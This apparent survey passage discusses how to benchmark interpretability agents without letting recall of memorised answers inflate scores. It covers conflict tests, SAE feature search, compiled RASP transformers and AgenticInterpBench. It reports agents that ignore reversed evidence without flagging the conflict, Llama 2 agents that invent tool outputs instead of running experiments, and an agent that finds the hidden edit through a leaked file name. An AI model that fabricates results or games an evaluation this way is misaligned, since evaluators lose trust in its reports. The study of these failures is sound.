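Here $a$ is the agent's answer, and $E$, $E_w$ and $E_r$ are the original, withdrawn and reversed data. The benchmark's answer is $c^\star$, and the answer that the reversed data support is $c'$. The flag is an explicit statement that the question can't be answered from the data.

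Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, but their EGA was only 41%. When the data supported a different answer, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the dataset but still chose it as "the only option left".

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless identifiers in the ten questions about genes. This left the evidence intact but made prior knowledge much harder to use.

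| Claude agents on the ten gene questions | Real names | Meaningless identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could read the reversed data but often didn't act on it when they had an answer of their own. Competition from memory is a plausible main explanation, but it may not be the only one, because the identifiers also removed other clues to meaning.

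This should make people cautious about extending the noise result to newer backbone models. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% correctly across all 18 questions and had an EGA of 35%, while the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 87% correctly and had an EGA of 56%. Six agents are too few to establish a trend, and part of Haiku's lead in EGA came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that evidence was missing. Still, more knowledgeable models may be more likely to ignore their data.

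No one seems to have run the conflict test on interpretability agents yet. The easiest version would relabel the heads by moving each head's query, key, value and output matrices together to a new place in the same layer, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes. The network would behave exactly as before, but the published head numbers would be wrong.

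The best swap is between two heads in layer 10, the name mover 10.0 and the negative name mover 10.7. Their roles are opposites, and no other layer has two benchmark heads with different roles. After the swap, patching "10.0" would raise the margin between the two names instead of lowering it, so an agent that still called 10.0 a name mover would be following the paper rather than its experiment. In other layers, the experimenter could swap a circuit head with one outside the circuit, such as 9.9 with 9.4, and ask about both.

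The experimenter could go further by altering the target model itself, for example by knocking out the three name movers and leaving the backup heads to do the task. When Wang and colleagues did this, head 10.7 switched from lowering the margin to raising it. An agent that recited the circuit from memory would be wrong about both head 10.7 and the missing name movers.

A cruder option is to replace the trained network with an untrained one. *DISSOLVR* (2026) did this to test a language model that explains the predictions of a chemical solubility model. Over 30 prompts, its explanations of a trained predictor and a randomly initialised one had little in common. That shows the explanations depend on the evidence, but they could still be wrong, so a conflict test also needs a correct answer for the altered network.

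The scoring would have to change as well. Zhang and Li found that agents are penalised for following reversed data when a benchmark keeps its original answer key, and that judge models given that key penalise them too. The judge would need the corrected roles for the IOI swap, but it should not see the head numbers, because GPT-5 has partly memorised the old ones.

An agent is sometimes right to trust its memory over its tools. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, compared GPT-4o's answers from memory with its answers using tools, and the two disagreed on 14.1% of questions. The tool-based answer was right in about half of those disagreements and the remembered one in about a fifth. An agent that recognises GPT-2 small and sees head 10.0 suppressing the right name might reasonably suspect a broken tool, but it should then report the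 discrepancy. The scoring could count such reports separately from answers that repeat the paper without mentioning the discrepancy. In Zhang and Li's experiment, most of the runs that kept the original answer despite reversed data never mentioned a conflict.

The agent's experiments must also be its only way to discover the edit. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents detected a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. An interpretability agent that can run its own code could download the public GPT-2 weights and compare them with the altered ones. A fixed set of tools, like the one Haklay and colleagues used, would reduce this risk.

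## Can features with public labels test discovery?

Researchers have published few circuits, but they have extracted hundreds of thousands of features. A benchmark could use features that no paper has discussed. However, public catalogues list many of these features, each with a number and usually a short label, and a backbone model may have learned parts of a catalogue in training.

### Where the numbers and labels come from

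A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a target model's activations as a sum of a few features. It takes the hidden state $h$ at one layer and computes an activation $z_f$ for each of its $m$ features. For any given token, nearly all of these are zero. It then rebuilds the state as

$$\hat h=b+\sum_{f=0}^{m-1} z_f\,d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the direction that belongs to feature $f$ and $b$ is a constant vector. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary. The number $f$ is only a feature's place in the list, so feature 62610 at layer 9 has nothing to do with feature 62610 at layer 20.

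Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of such dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia documents their features. A language model usually generates each label from the texts on which the feature is most active. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, a small team can label a whole dictionary and publish the result.

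Public labels can misdescribe what a feature responds to. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a Gemma 2 feature that the standard method labelled as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The paper's agent tested that label on new prompts and found that the feature responded mainly to informal French. Across 60 features, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the backbone model, one of the agent's revised labels beat the original 83% of the time. However, each original label competed with up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini as the backbone, revisions won only 64% of the time.

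### What a backbone model could remember

If a benchmark gives the agent a feature number and asks what the feature responds to, the expected answer is the published label. A model that had memorised the catalogue could recite that label. An agent that correctly answered "informal French" would lose marks if the published label was about troubleshooting.

If the benchmark gives the concept and asks for the feature, the answer is a number. As with head numbers, a correct answer before any experiment would suggest recall. Even one would be strong evidence here, because the dictionary has 131,072 features. But feature numbers are probably harder to learn than the head numbers of the IOI circuit, which are repeated often.

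Training data can also leak general expectations about which features a dictionary contains. People who follow the field expect features for individual languages, programming code and common topics, so an agent could sensibly guess that an unknown feature responds to text in a particular language. These expectations help less when the question already names the concept, but they may still help the agent choose which confusions to test for, such as Portuguese text versus English text about Portugal.

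### Finding one feature among 131,072

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, built a benchmark in which the required answer is the number. Its 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, from cats and Turkish to tax filing and drug doses, and three of the concepts appear at two layers. The target model is Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the features come from its Gemma Scope dictionaries at layers 9 and 20.

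The agent is told the concept, the target model and the dictionary. It writes test texts, up to 64 per request, and a tool returns either the most active features or the activations of features the agent specifies. The agent can repeat this any number of times within an hour, then submits one feature. Tan and colleagues use texts the agent never sees to compare this feature with an "expert" feature they selected in advance.

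The first score, Rank, measures how prominent the feature is. On each text that expresses the concept, the evaluator sorts all 131,072 features by activation and notes the feature's place. If $r_f$ is the average place of the submitted feature and $r_{\exp}$ that of the expert feature,

$$\mathrm{Rank}=100\times\frac{2\,r_{\exp}}{r_f+r_{\exp}}$$

so a feature as prominent as the expert's scores 100, and the maximum is 200.

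Activation measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from control texts, including near misses. It is $100\times\max(0,\,2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1)$, where AUROC is the probability that a random text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a random control text does, with ties counting half.

For Steering, the evaluator adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d_f$ to the hidden state while Gemma answers 20 ordinary requests. A judge model, GPT-4o, rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in each answer. With $T$ for the average rating,

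$$\mathrm{Steering}=100\times\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{T_f-\max(T_{\mathrm{base}},\,T_{\mathrm{random}})}{4}\right)$$

where the two comparison ratings come from the unmodified model and from a random direction of the same length. The overall score is the plain average of the three.

| Score | Expert feature | Best agent | Backbone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100.00 | 75.35 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Activation | 98.92 | 92.91 | Kimi K3 |
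| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 | Grok 4.6 |
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 | Kimi K3 |

Ten agents took part, with three runs per task. The overall scores of Claude Opus 5 (65.41) and Claude Sonnet 5 (65.04) were too close to Kimi K3's for the order to mean much.

Part of the gap to the expert arises because Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts to choose the reference features, which gave the expert features an advantage on Activation. In the Portuguese task, for example, the expert feature perfectly separated Portuguese from everything else on the evaluation texts. But on texts that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during its search, the same feature reached 33.67 on an English passage about the Portuguese language and only 20.96 and 26.81 on two passages in Portuguese.

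Sol submitted a different feature, which did not activate on the English passage. This feature also separated the evaluation texts perfectly, and it steered slightly better than the expert's (88.75 against 85.00). But its activations were weak, so its average place was 643 against the expert's 13. This gave it a Rank score of 4 and an overall score of 64, against 95 for the expert. Sol had good experimental grounds for its choice but lost about a third of the marks because the reference feature was more prominent.

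The Steering gap is harder to explain away, since the selection procedure that Tan and colleagues describe relied mostly on activations. Even in Steering, the expert's score is not an upper limit. On real estate listings, agents found two features with steering effects of 90 and 94, against 39 for the expert, although steering with them often made Gemma's answers incoherent.

### With the network off

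Tan and colleagues disabled external network access for every agent, partly to "prevent data contamination". This stopped the agents from looking up a concept on Neuronpedia or finding the benchmark's files online, but it could not rule out recall from training data. The paper's appendix prints all 20 expert numbers, so later models may be trained on this answer key too.

An agent that had memorised those numbers could have submitted them without running any tests and scored 85.56. No agent scored close to that, so none submitted the whole key from memory, but some may have remembered part of it. Claude Opus 5 chose the expert feature in 25 of its 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 24. On 13 tasks, every agent chose another feature at least once, and Opus 5 matched the expert in only 5 of its 39 runs. On the other seven, it matched in 20 of 21. Those seven concepts may have been easy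 to find, but a model that remembered their numbers would produce the same pattern.

The search records support the first explanation. In another 27 runs, Opus 5 tested the expert feature directly and then chose a different one, which an agent would be unlikely to do if it remembered that number as the answer. Sol's first search returned the 80 most active features for each of eight passages, and its Portuguese feature was not among them. Sol found it only after widening the search to 500.

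A more direct check would be to look for runs in which an agent asked about the expert feature before the tool had returned it. The tool accepts any number, so a model that remembered 62610 as the cat feature could have tested it at once. Tan and colleagues do not report whether this happened, but they kept the records of all 600 runs, so checking would need no new experiments. They also report no recall test in which the backbone models had to name features without tools.

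Future versions could easily remove this leak by having the tool give every SAE feature a new random number for each run. Renumbering the features, like renumbering the heads in a layer, does not change the result, and the agent would still have everything it needs for its experiments.

### Rejecting the wrong cat feature

Recall would be easiest on the Cat task, because Tan and colleagues took its expert feature from a public steering preset on Neuronpedia. All ten agents got the same Steering score on it, as they would if they had all chosen that feature. But they could have found the feature without having memorised its number, because it was the third most active in the dictionary on a simple sentence about a cat on a windowsill.

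The records from Claude Opus 5 show how it chose among the candidates. They include these activations:

| Text about | Feature 19127 | Feature 2662 | Feature 62610 (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat asleep on a windowsill | 32.92 | 19.88 | 30.96 |
| A "copycat killer" | 44.00 | not given | 1.27 |
| A catalytic converter | 24.54 | not given | 0.00 |
| Whiskers and pouncing | not given | 43.83 | 27.17 |
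| Purring and tortoiseshell fur | not given | 5.49 | 45.92 |

Feature 19127 was the most active on the windowsill sentence, so an agent that stopped there would have submitted it. Opus 5 wrote sentences that contained the letters "cat" but did not mention an animal, saw that 19127 still responded, and rejected it. Feature 2662 responded strongly to whiskers and pouncing but barely to purring. The expert feature responded to all the texts about cats and to almost nothing else. These tests were enough to justify Opus 5's choice, whatever it remembered about Gemma Scope.

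The explanation of the rejected feature, 19127, is less certain. Tan and colleagues describe it as a detector of the letters "cat". Yet in the Portuguese task, which uses the same layer, Kimi K3 found that 19127 reached 35.33 on an English passage about a market and 39.75 on its Spanish translation, neither of which contains those letters. The feature probably responds to something broader, and Opus 5 was right to reject it even if the stated reason was wrong. A wrong explanation would not change the benchmark score, which depends only on the chosen feature.

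Opus 5 also ignored the results of a good experiment in one Portuguese run. It wrote matching passages in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). It scored 13.9 overall on that run. An agent reciting the expert number would not have made this mistake.

### Hidden functions and synthetic neurons

A benchmark can avoid the catalogue of public labels by using functions whose behavior its designers chose themselves. In 2023, *FIND* hid more than 2,000 such functions behind a command that takes an input and returns an output. A thousand work on numbers, another thousand work on strings, and the rest imitate parts of a language model. To make an artificial neuron for "road transport", the researchers prompted the language model Vicuna-13B to judge whether a word belonged to that concept, and used its probability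 of answering yes as the neuron's activation. Other functions return facts with a built-in exception. One, for example, returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia, in which case it returns "undefined".

The agent sees only the name of a script, which gives it nothing to recall, but two or three capitals are enough to suggest the main rule. Only further tests would reveal the exception, and the scoring did not reward those tests much. For each function, an evaluator model used the agent's description to pick the matching example from each of ten groups of three. Where there was an exception, only two of the ten groups tested it, so the evaluator could get the other eight right from a description of the main rule alone.

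An agent built on GPT-4 scored 0.56 on the concept neurons and 0.78 on the facts, where random picking would give 0.33. Giving it ten example inputs at the start, two of them related to the function, raised those scores to 0.89 and 0.92. A version that could read the examples but not run experiments scored 0.89 and 0.74. Running experiments therefore helped GPT-4 on facts but not on concepts, where most of the difficulty was finding a relevant word.

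Agents built on Llama 2 often invented a function's outputs instead of running it. They scored 0.34 on the concept neurons, about the same as random picking, so inventing outputs did not earn a good score on that part of *FIND*. They did somewhat better on facts, at 0.46 and 0.47, perhaps because general knowledge supplied part of the answer. These models are long out of date. The functions have been public since 2023 and could be in newer models' training data, but the same code can generate new ones.

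The builders of MAIA then made 85 synthetic neurons for images. Each was an object detector given a written concept to detect, and its activation was the detector's confidence. Some neurons responded to a single concept, such as stripes. Others responded to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier labelling system 73% of the time. Human experts described a quarter of the neurons, and the judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to theirs 53% of the time. The concepts were fairly simple, and MAIA could request the 15 images that activated a neuron most, so it could often start with a good guess.

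Later work made guessing less useful. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 image-recognition models that each depend on a planted attribute. For instance, the score for a bird drops unless the bird is on a beach. Some dependencies deliberately contradict what an informed guesser would expect. One suit detector responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. Their agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better when it checked its conclusions on new images and revised them.

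MAIA is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses it to label visual concepts in SAEs, with an instruction to conclude after 25 rounds. There are now synthetic benchmarks for SAEs as well. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Claude improved its score on one of these partly by finding and adapting an algorithm from a 2010 paper. This is ordinary research, because the paper supplied a method and not the answer to the test.

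*FIND* and the synthetic neurons test whether an agent can describe behaviour from inputs and outputs. Neither has an internal mechanism worth explaining, so other researchers plant whole circuits in transformers.

### Features from an untrained network

Another option is to train a new SAE and score the agent's explanations of its features without a reference answer. In the usual procedure, an explanation scores well if a language model can use it to predict the feature's activations on new text. Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe this procedure in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, and it resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons. Recalling public labels would not help the agent, since the new features have none.

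But a high score does not mean the agent has discovered something the target model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on transformers with randomly initialised weights. They used Pythia language models of many sizes and randomised them in several ways. In many settings, SAE features from the random models got explanation scores similar to those of features from the trained models.

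A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about the words it reads. If one of its features is active whenever the word "cat" appears, the label "the word cat" predicts that feature very well, even though the network has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely running the same scoring on a randomised network.

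The explanation score therefore measures whether a label predicts when a feature is active, but it cannot show that the target model uses the feature. The Steering score in SAEScientist-Bench comes closer to testing that, because an untrained network could not answer in fluent Portuguese, whichever direction the evaluator added.

Explanation scores also depend heavily on how researchers compute them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues compared four explanation measures on two target models. Together, choices about the scoring procedure caused more variation than the choice of SAE architecture did, and the list of top-scoring features changed with the text sample even when the average score was stable. An agent's score on new features is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also use the same procedure to score a simple labelling system and an untrained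 copy of the target model.

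## Do compiled transformers supply answers that cannot be recalled?

A backbone model can't recall the explanation of a network that no one has explained, but testing an agent also requires a correct explanation to grade against. Compiled transformers provide one. A researcher writes a short program, and a compiler computes the weights of a transformer that runs it, so the researcher knows from the program what each component does.

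Published circuits don't offer that certainty. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) swapped the outputs of single components in GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI sentences and found that some components outside the published circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP layer changed the output 99.9% of the time, but Wang and colleagues had not studied that layer, so there is no published description of its role to grade an agent against.

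### From a program to weights

The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position without using values from other positions, as an MLP layer does. Two operations together do the work of an attention head. "Select" marks which positions each position should read, and "aggregate" averages the values found there. RASP has no loops over the sequence, so familiar algorithms have to be written differently. For example, a RASP program sorts a list by counting, for each element, how many others are smaller, and using that count as the element's new position.

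*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler for RASP. Its main example is a three-line program that computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

| Line of the program | What it computes | Result for the input x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | Whether each token is "x" | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Which positions each position reads | Itself and everything before it |
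| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | The average of `is_x` over those positions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Tracr turns this into weights in six steps.

1. It draws the program as a graph. The tokens and their positions go in at one end, and `frac_prevs` comes out at the other.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. The variable `is_x`, for instance, can only be 0 or 1.
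3. It translates each operation separately. The check for "x" becomes a small MLP, and the select and aggregate operations together become one attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers. The head needs the MLP's result, but each transformer layer runs its attention before its MLP, so the head has to go in the second layer. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing.
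5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. This model has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The head has to produce a clean average, although softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero. Tracr gets very close by using extreme scores. A selected token scores 1, an unselected token 0 and the marker at the start of the sequence ½, and Tracr multiplies all of these by 100. At the third position of the example, the head selects three tokens and ignores the fourth, so the weight on each selected token is

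$$\frac{e^{100}}{3e^{100}+e^{50}+1}\approx\frac13$$

The values of `is_x` at those three positions are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes 1/3. The start marker matters only if the head selects nothing, because the marker then receives almost all of the attention.

The answer key for this network is therefore complete. The MLP in the first layer detects "x", the head in the second layer averages the results, and nothing else contributes.

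### Why compiled weights look unnatural

Gradient descent would hardly ever produce a network as tidy as a compiled transformer. Most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero. Each variable keeps its own dimensions through every layer, even where nothing uses it, so a researcher can read off the whole computation by printing the residual stream. Trained networks generally represent many features in fewer dimensions, so the features overlap. An agent could do well on compiled transformers just by listing the nonzero weights, but it would learn nothing about a trained model that way. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a "minimum bar".

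They also tried to make the networks more natural by freezing all the other weights and training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The running-fraction model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model also gave almost perfect answers, but its internal states no longer matched the original's (the average cosine similarity was around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The original uses a separate dimension for each target position, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a number along one dimension. The answer key was therefore no longer exactly right, and checking only the outputs would not have revealed the error.

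### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers from scratch and checked the mechanism throughout training. In these semi-synthetic transformers, gradient descent sets the weights, but the components have to perform the functions specified by a known program.

Each component of the compiled model was first paired with one in the same layer of the new transformer. An MLP was paired with that layer's MLP, and an attention head with a randomly chosen head. In the running-fraction model, the averaging head was paired with head 2 of the second layer.

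Training then uses interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. For a network $N$, write $N(b \mid V \leftarrow s)$ for its output on a base input $b$ when component $V$ has the activation it would have had on another input $s$. If $P$ is the compiled model and $T$ the new transformer, the first loss is

$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(P(b\mid V\leftarrow s),\;T(b\mid V'\leftarrow s)\big)$$

where $V'$ is the component paired with $V$. Suppose the base input is x, a, c, x and the other input is a, a, x, x. Swapping the MLP's output in the compiled model makes the head average 0, 0, 1, 1, so the answer becomes 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The loss penalises the new transformer if the same swap gives any other answer.

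An earlier method, interchange intervention training, used this loss together with one for giving correct answers. Gupta and colleagues found that spare components, which have no role in the program, often did part of the work anyway. Their strict version therefore adds a third loss:

$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\;T(b\mid U\leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here $U$ is a spare component and $y_b$ is the right answer for the base input, so swapping $U$ must leave the answer unchanged. Later models were trained with a random half of the spare components swapped at once. This discourages spare components from learning to stand in for each other, as the backup name movers do for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

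The resulting weights look much more natural. For the running-fraction task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in three networks of the same size. The KL divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the semi-synthetic one (0 would mean identical distributions). Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card.

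The answer key has some gaps, however. The third loss lets spare components add a constant to the output. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of every spare component in the running-fraction model with its average, none of the model's answers stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction. An agent that ran this experiment could reasonably report that the official circuit is incomplete. The training also allows a head to have any attention pattern, as long as its output has the right effect.

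Earlier tests, mostly on published circuits that people had worked out by hand, found two circuit-finding algorithms, ACDC and one other, about equally good. On the planted circuits in 16 of the semi-synthetic transformers, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

### Getting a language model to write the programs

InterpBench contains 86 networks, nearly all based on RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from *TracrBench*, a collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled because writing RASP by hand is slow.

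Thurnherr and Scheurer gave language models a description of the task, a guide to RASP with parts of its source code, and 20 worked examples. A program counted as correct only if it ran without errors, agreed with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's validator, compiled to weights, and produced a transformer that gave the right answers on the same inputs.

With five attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo produced correct RASP programs for 57 of 101 tasks. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the algorithms were not the obstacle. Most of its successes were on the shorter programs, and its score dropped to 0.29 out of 1 when Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each task by the number of RASP operations it needed. They suspected that the models' training data contained little RASP, and wrote the missing programs themselves to complete a set of 121.

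That result describes models from 2024, and no one seems to have published a newer figure, so it doesn't establish a limit on what current models can write. The supply of ready-made programs has grown slowly, though. In March 2026, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* still listed TracrBench and InterpBench as the available RASP benchmarks.

### 163 components with known roles

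InterpBench was meant for algorithms that search for circuits, and it has no written descriptions of what the components do. In June 2026, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* added descriptions to create AgenticInterpBench, a test for agents. It covers 84 circuits with 163 components, none of them from the IOI tasks. The researchers traced each component back to the line of the program it carries out, then gave the component a one-sentence description and one of five tags.

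| Tag | Type of component | Role | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP layer | Changes the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP layer | Merges two or more earlier results | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP layer | Detects a property and gives a yes-or-no signal | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Moves a value from one position to another | 11 |

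The agent receives the target model, five examples of its inputs and outputs, and the list of components in the circuit, but no description of the task. For each component, it writes and runs code to observe the component's behaviour, then proposes a hypothesis. It must test the hypothesis by intervening on the component. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three in all. It sees the five tags only after it has studied every component, so they can't influence its hypotheses. Finally, it assigns the tags, describes each component's role and says what task the whole circuit performs.

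The procedure worked well on one component of the running-fraction circuit and less well on the other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone model, the agent found that the first-layer MLP's output for "x" was very different from its output for other tokens (a distance of 2.65, compared with at most 0.07 between the other tokens). It hypothesised that the MLP detects "x" and tested this by patching in the MLP's output from a different token. The circuit's answers changed almost exactly as they would have if the token itself had changed.

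One agent correctly reported that the averaging head combines signals from earlier positions into a running fraction, but it also said the head attends mostly to the "x" tokens. In the program, the head attends equally to every token so far, so the description got half marks. The agent planned to validate the description by replacing the head's output with its average, which can show that the head matters but can't distinguish between the two attention patterns. Training doesn't fix a head's attention pattern, so the program alone can't show that the agent was wrong. Someone would have to check the trained head's attention weights.

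The benchmark reports four measures. Tag accuracy is the share of components with the right tag. Description quality is the judge models' score of 0, ½ or 1 for each component, averaged over components. Task accuracy is the share of circuits whose overall task the agent identified, according to the judge models. The fourth measure is the share of code runs that finished without an error.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
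|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag accuracy | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task accuracy | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

These scores partly measure programming skill. Human raters thought GPT-5.4 designed the best validation experiments (1.71 out of 2, against 1.24 for Claude), but nearly half of its code failed, often because of mistakes with tensor shapes or the helper functions. GPT-5.4 left more components without a confirmed hypothesis than the other two proprietary models did. A low score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can't reason about circuits.

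### How much could an agent guess?

The best tag accuracy, 79%, is less impressive because an agent would get 44% (72 of 163) by answering "mapper" for every component.

A slightly better rule uses the component names, which show whether each component is an MLP layer or a head. Only a head can move information between positions, so anyone who understands transformers can match three of the tags to MLP layers and two to heads. Answering "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head would get 104 right, or 64%. Qwen3-Coder, which wrote and ran code on every circuit, scored only three percentage points higher.

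That rule relies on knowing which tags are most common. An agent that chose at random among the tags that suit each type of component would average 38%. But real agents also have the five examples, which often reveal the answer. At least 39 of the 59 programs that InterpBench took from TracrBench treat each number in the list separately, for example by taking its square root, doubling it or checking whether it is prime. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so such a program needs only one MLP layer. An agent that is shown a circuit with one MLP layer and an example in which 4, 9, 16 becomes 2, 3, 4 can write "this component takes the square root of each element" without loading the model. It would probably get full marks on every measure of explanation.

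The circuits are small enough for guessing to matter a great deal, with 1.94 components on average and never more than ten. Descriptions are harder to guess than tags, and their scores separate the models better. Qwen3-Coder came within 12 points of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tags but scored less than half as much on descriptions.

Task accuracy is the measure that depends least on looking inside the network. The agent's instructions for the final summary include the line "If the mechanisms conflict with the examples, prioritize the examples." That is sensible for describing a task, but it means an agent can misunderstand every component and still describe the task correctly. Examples can also be enough to reconstruct a small program automatically. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a tool that searches for programs in C-RASP, a relative of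 RASP, that fit a set of examples, with a limit of 300 seconds. As expected, the tool found no fully accurate program for four tasks that C-RASP can't express, such as parity (telling whether a count is odd or even).

Informed guessing is therefore a bigger problem for AgenticInterpBench than recall. Its circuits are not famous enough to be recalled, but many of its answers are the obvious guesses. Tan and colleagues' feature benchmark is harder to guess in this way, because the answer is one number out of 131,072.

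### What the experiments added

Besides removing the observation stage, the researchers ran the whole benchmark once more without the validation stage.

| Backbone model | Task: full agent | Task: no observation | Task: no validation | Tags: full agent | Tags: no observation | Tags: no validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% | 74% | 66% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% | 79% | 72% | 73% |
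| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% | 76% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25% | 23% | 24% | 67% | 65% | 68% |

Task accuracy dropped in every case, by 1 to 18 percentage points. Most component scores also fell, but GPT-5.4 wrote slightly better descriptions without observation, and Qwen3-Coder assigned slightly more correct tags without validation.

The losses of 10 points or more for Claude and Gemini suggest that examining the network helped, but some of the benefit may have come from more attempts. An agent without validation submits its first hypothesis, while the full agent can go through three, and a second attempt may help even if the experiment that prompted it was poor. The agent without validation could also still observe the target model, so neither ablation gives a no-experiment baseline, the score that the same backbone model would get without examining the network at all.

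Claude Code's runs on 31 of the circuits, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone model, show more clearly how little the scores depend on causal tests. It never loaded the target model in 4 runs, only observed activations or attention in 12, and intervened on the network in the other 15. It still matched the structured agent's task accuracy of about 77%.

The structured agent did have better tags and descriptions on those circuits, where one would expect experiments to help. But unlike Claude Code, it was also instructed to study each component in turn. A fairer test of whether experiments help would keep the instructions the same and compare runs with an intervention to runs without one, separately for easy and hard circuits. With only 31 runs, the groups would be too small to conclude much from.

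### The answer key is public

The solutions to these circuits are online, even if no one writes papers about them. Gupta and colleagues released the trained networks with files that list every connection in each circuit, and the programs' source code is on GitHub. Their paper and TracrBench both print long lists of the tasks. AgenticInterpBench then added and released a plain-language description of each component.

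The four backbone models came out before the benchmark, so they can't have learned its component descriptions. They could have learned the programs, some of which had been public since 2024, and a model that has memorized a RASP program can easily work out what its components do. Later models may have been trained on both the programs and the descriptions. The running-fraction program is the most exposed. It is the main example in the Tracr paper, one of the test cases in InterpBench, and the worked example in AgenticInterpBench, where it appears with its answer key and a transcript of an agent solving it.

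A researcher could detect recall here from head numbers, as happened with IOI, because Gupta and colleagues chose the heads at random. The researcher could describe each task to a backbone model, withhold the list of components and ask for the numbers of the 43 heads. A guess would be right a quarter of the time in a layer with four heads.

The same random pairing makes a partial fix easy. Retraining a network with a different pairing gives it new head numbers and weights, but the roles that an agent has to explain would stay the same.

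### Writing new programs and keeping them private

The more complete fix is to write programs that no one has published. The main advantage of compiled transformers over published circuits is that people can write, compile and train on a new RASP program within a day, but can't produce a new IOI analysis on demand. TracrBench's five checks would catch most faulty programs automatically. The benchmark's makers could keep the programs private during testing and release them afterwards so others could check the marking. Running the agent is also affordable, at about $148 for all 84 circuits with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $34 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

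An agent can't recall a newly written program, but it can still guess what the program does. For example, tripling each number is as easy to guess in a private program as in a public one. Programs assembled at random from basic operations would be harder to guess, and other researchers have generated these in large numbers to train models that translate weights back into code. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that such programs are often hard to decipher and don't resemble realistic algorithms. This is a serious drawback if a person has to write the answer key, but software could draft descriptions directly from the program's operations.

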